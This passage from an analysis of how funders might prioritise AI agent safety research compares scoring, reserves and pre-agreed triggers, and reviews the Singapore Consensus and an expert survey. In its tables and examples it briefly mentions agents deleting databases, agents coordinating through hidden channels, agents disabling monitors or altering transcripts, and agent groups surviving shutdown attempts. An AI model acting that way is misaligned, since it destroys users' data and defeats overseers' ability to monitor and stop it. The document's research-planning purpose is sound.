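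This advice is widely known. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and its first principle is least privilege. An agent should have only the access it needs for its current task, and should lose that access when the task changes. The report divides the work among three groups:

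- Developers of agents limit permissions to the task and check each use of a tool before it runs.
- Organisations that deploy agents require fresh authorisation for anything outside the task.
- Cloud companies provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Government bodies in Singapore and China have issued similar guidance, but least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that market incentives alone did not lead companies to use them.

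In such cases, promoting a known measure may save more than a research project. Suppose separate credentials would prevent 80% of the $200 million in yearly losses from destructive mistakes. If a $1 million campaign persuaded operators responsible for 5% of those losses to adopt separate credentials, it would prevent $8 million in losses. With the same 20% chance that nobody else would have persuaded them, the campaign's expected savings are $1.6 million, twice the value of the research project based on field rates alone.

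Engineering alone will not solve every problem. For example, separate credentials do not help when an agent's job is to change live databases. Addressing most harms therefore takes both engineering and research.

| Candidate | What operators can do now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes | Separate credentials, tested backups, confirmation of irreversible actions | Finding hazards automatically, and asking for confirmation rarely enough that people keep reading |
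| Prompt injection | Keep agents that read outsiders' text away from private data or from ways to send it out | Making a model reliably tell its operator's instructions from an attacker's |
| Compromised components | Approve an exact version of each component and run it without valuable credentials | Recognising a malicious component before anyone has used it |
| Groups of agents | Block unplanned channels between agents and investigate any that appear | Predicting when agents will coordinate, and detecting it when they alter their transcripts |

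Zhang observes that the engineering can take an industrial effort, which universities may be badly placed to provide. Academic funders who want defences in real products may therefore need to pay for work inside companies or on widely used open-source software.

### Three ways to combine the evidence

#### A single score

A funder can calculate a score for each project and fund projects from the highest score down. This makes the assumptions visible, so others can challenge them. But small differences in score are weak evidence that one project is better than another. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their scores differ by a factor of 100, and treats a factor of about 30 or less as a close call. In the worked example, the highest and lowest scores differ by less than a factor of five in both the first and last calculations.

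That standard is for comparing very different global problems, and a funder comparing four kinds of agent failure might reasonably accept a smaller gap. Still, a factor of five based on guesses is a weak reason to give one project all the funding. 80,000 Hours also recommends that large groups spread out across several problems, and that each member consider how the group's overall allocation should change and where they have an advantage over the others. So a laboratory that already studies software components might work on those even if another topic scores slightly higher.

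#### A fixed reserve

A funder can set aside part of its budget, such as a quarter, for threats that have not yet caused incidents. The reserve keeps a run of other incidents from drawing money away from long-term work, and the funder does not have to invent a probability for each threat. But the size of the reserve is arbitrary, and researchers could use it to fund work on any disaster they can imagine.

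Entry conditions would improve the reserve for threats without incidents. The funder could require applicants to point to a demonstrated attack, a known weakness or a precursor, and to state what they expect to observe within two years if the threat is real. The funder should also decide when a threat leaves the reserve. Since July 2026, groups of agents that break into another company's systems no longer count as a threat without incidents, but a group that survives a serious attempt to shut it down still counts as one.

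#### Triggers agreed in advance

The third option is to decide beforehand which events will move money. These examples are illustrative.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two independent sources together confirm ten harmful prompt injections in a quarter | Move 10% of the budget to prompt injection |
| New models cause harm in fewer than 2% of rebuilt accidents | Move half of the money for research on accidents to measuring what still goes wrong in real use |
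| Agents at a second company disable a monitor and coordinate through a hidden channel | Start a study within a month, paid for from the reserve |
| Investigators search for a precursor for two years and find none | Cut spending on that threat by a third |

Triggers let the budget change with the evidence without a new argument each time, and the second and fourth examples can reduce spending as well as increase it. But triggers require comparable counts, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that there is no standard for reporting security incidents with AI agents. A raw count could also set off a trigger just because reporting improved, for example after New York's reporting law takes effect. It would be better to use a count from the same sources as before, divided by exposure where possible.

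People can also change a trigger after an event has met it. AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities that are supposed to lead to specific precautions. Casper and Mindermann report that some companies recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or new regulations took effect. Some of those revisions may have been sensible, but a funder should apply the agreed response first and change the trigger only for later events.

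These methods work best together. The score can set the initial division, the reserve can protect work on threats whose probability nobody can estimate, and the triggers can change both. With $10 million, the funder in the example might spend $3 million on compromised components, which scored well in every calculation, $2 million on destructive mistakes and $1.5 million on prompt injection. It could keep $2.5 million in reserve for severe threats, starting with groups of agents, and spend the last $1 million on measuring exposure and precursors. Another planner could reasonably choose a different division, but would have to say which input they disagreed with.

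### How institutions set priorities

#### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It started from research proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent attempts to set priorities. A draft went to a steering committee and all participants, and was revised over several rounds of written and in-person comments to find points of broad agreement.

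The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone was not enough, so the 2026 edition added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. The report also cites specific trends as reasons for research, such as an estimated rise of more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025 in realistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse.

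The report's account of its process does not include a rule for counting incidents or weighing them against threats that have not yet caused harm. For agents in the economy, it lists confinement to limit the effects of mistakes, defences against prompt injection, live monitoring, and tests of several agents working together. It does not specify which of these should get additional funding first, and its contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise its objectives. A funder can use the list to check for neglected topics, but would still have to estimate the value of each project.

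So many people can agree on a list of topics more easily than on a ranking. A contributor can usually accept a list that includes other people's topics as long as it also includes their own, but a ranking would place some contributors' topics below others. This may be why the document is more useful for its choice of topics than for the order it puts them in.

#### A survey that produced a ranking

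In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Experts scored areas from one to five for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress an extra $10 million could bring over two years. The researchers multiplied each area's two average scores.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
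| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

The method favors severe threats. It counted an area as important if solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. An expert who read this as the risk of a single disaster could ignore deleted databases, even if there were thousands of them. The product also doesn't account for how much work others are already doing.

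Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited to the survey responded, and most areas received few ratings. Four people rated access control, so its average importance would have fallen by a full point if one of them had given it a one instead of a five. The survey also ended in March 2025, before the Replit deletion and nearly all the agent incidents that planners now discuss.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that access control and supply-chain integrity probably need larger programmes over several years. Both are mostly security engineering, so their low tractability ratings may mean that $10 million is too little to change practice across an industry, even where the technical answer is known.

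#### Funders with stated methods

Health research offers clearer examples of rules for setting priorities. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* describes five approaches, based on the burden of disease, subjective judgement, variation in how doctors treat patients, expected payback, or value of information. Subjective judgement is probably the most common, according to the paper. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality sometimes starts from the burden of disease and asks for proposals on particular diseases. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has used value of information for many years.

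In health research, the closest equivalent to following incident data is starting from the burden of disease. This works better in health because countries record deaths and illnesses for whole populations, whether or not journalists cover them. Even so, Minelli and Baio report that institutions have been much slower to use value of information to choose research than regulators have been to use it in approving treatments.

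In AI safety, Coefficient Giving has published general criteria through the scale, solvability and neglectedness framework it created, but they do not specify how many incidents would justify moving a grant from one topic to another.

### Signs that the process is failing

If budget changes match press coverage more closely than they match changes in harm, the coverage may be driving research priorities. Coverage can also come late. For example, Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum that found discussions of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. After each budget change, planners can test for press influence by asking whether they would have made the change on the same evidence if no newspaper had reported it.

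A ranking may also depend too much on one source. The easiest test is to remove the largest source of incidents, as Kumar and colleagues did with their registry, and see whether the order changes. Relying on one group of experts can cause the same problem. If the people who estimate how much a project could achieve would also receive the grant, someone else should make a separate estimate. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate areas within their expertise, and 52 of the 53 rated at least one area both important and tractable. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

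Priorities that never change can be hard to notice because stability can look like good judgement. A planner can test for them by entering extreme values into the calculation, such as ten times as many database deletions or no precursors for five years, and checking whether the funding split changes. If it does not, the planner had settled on the split regardless of the incident data. Funders should also keep a dated record of each estimate and the reason for every change. If no finding reduces a programme's budget in three yearly reviews, someone from outside should review the programme.
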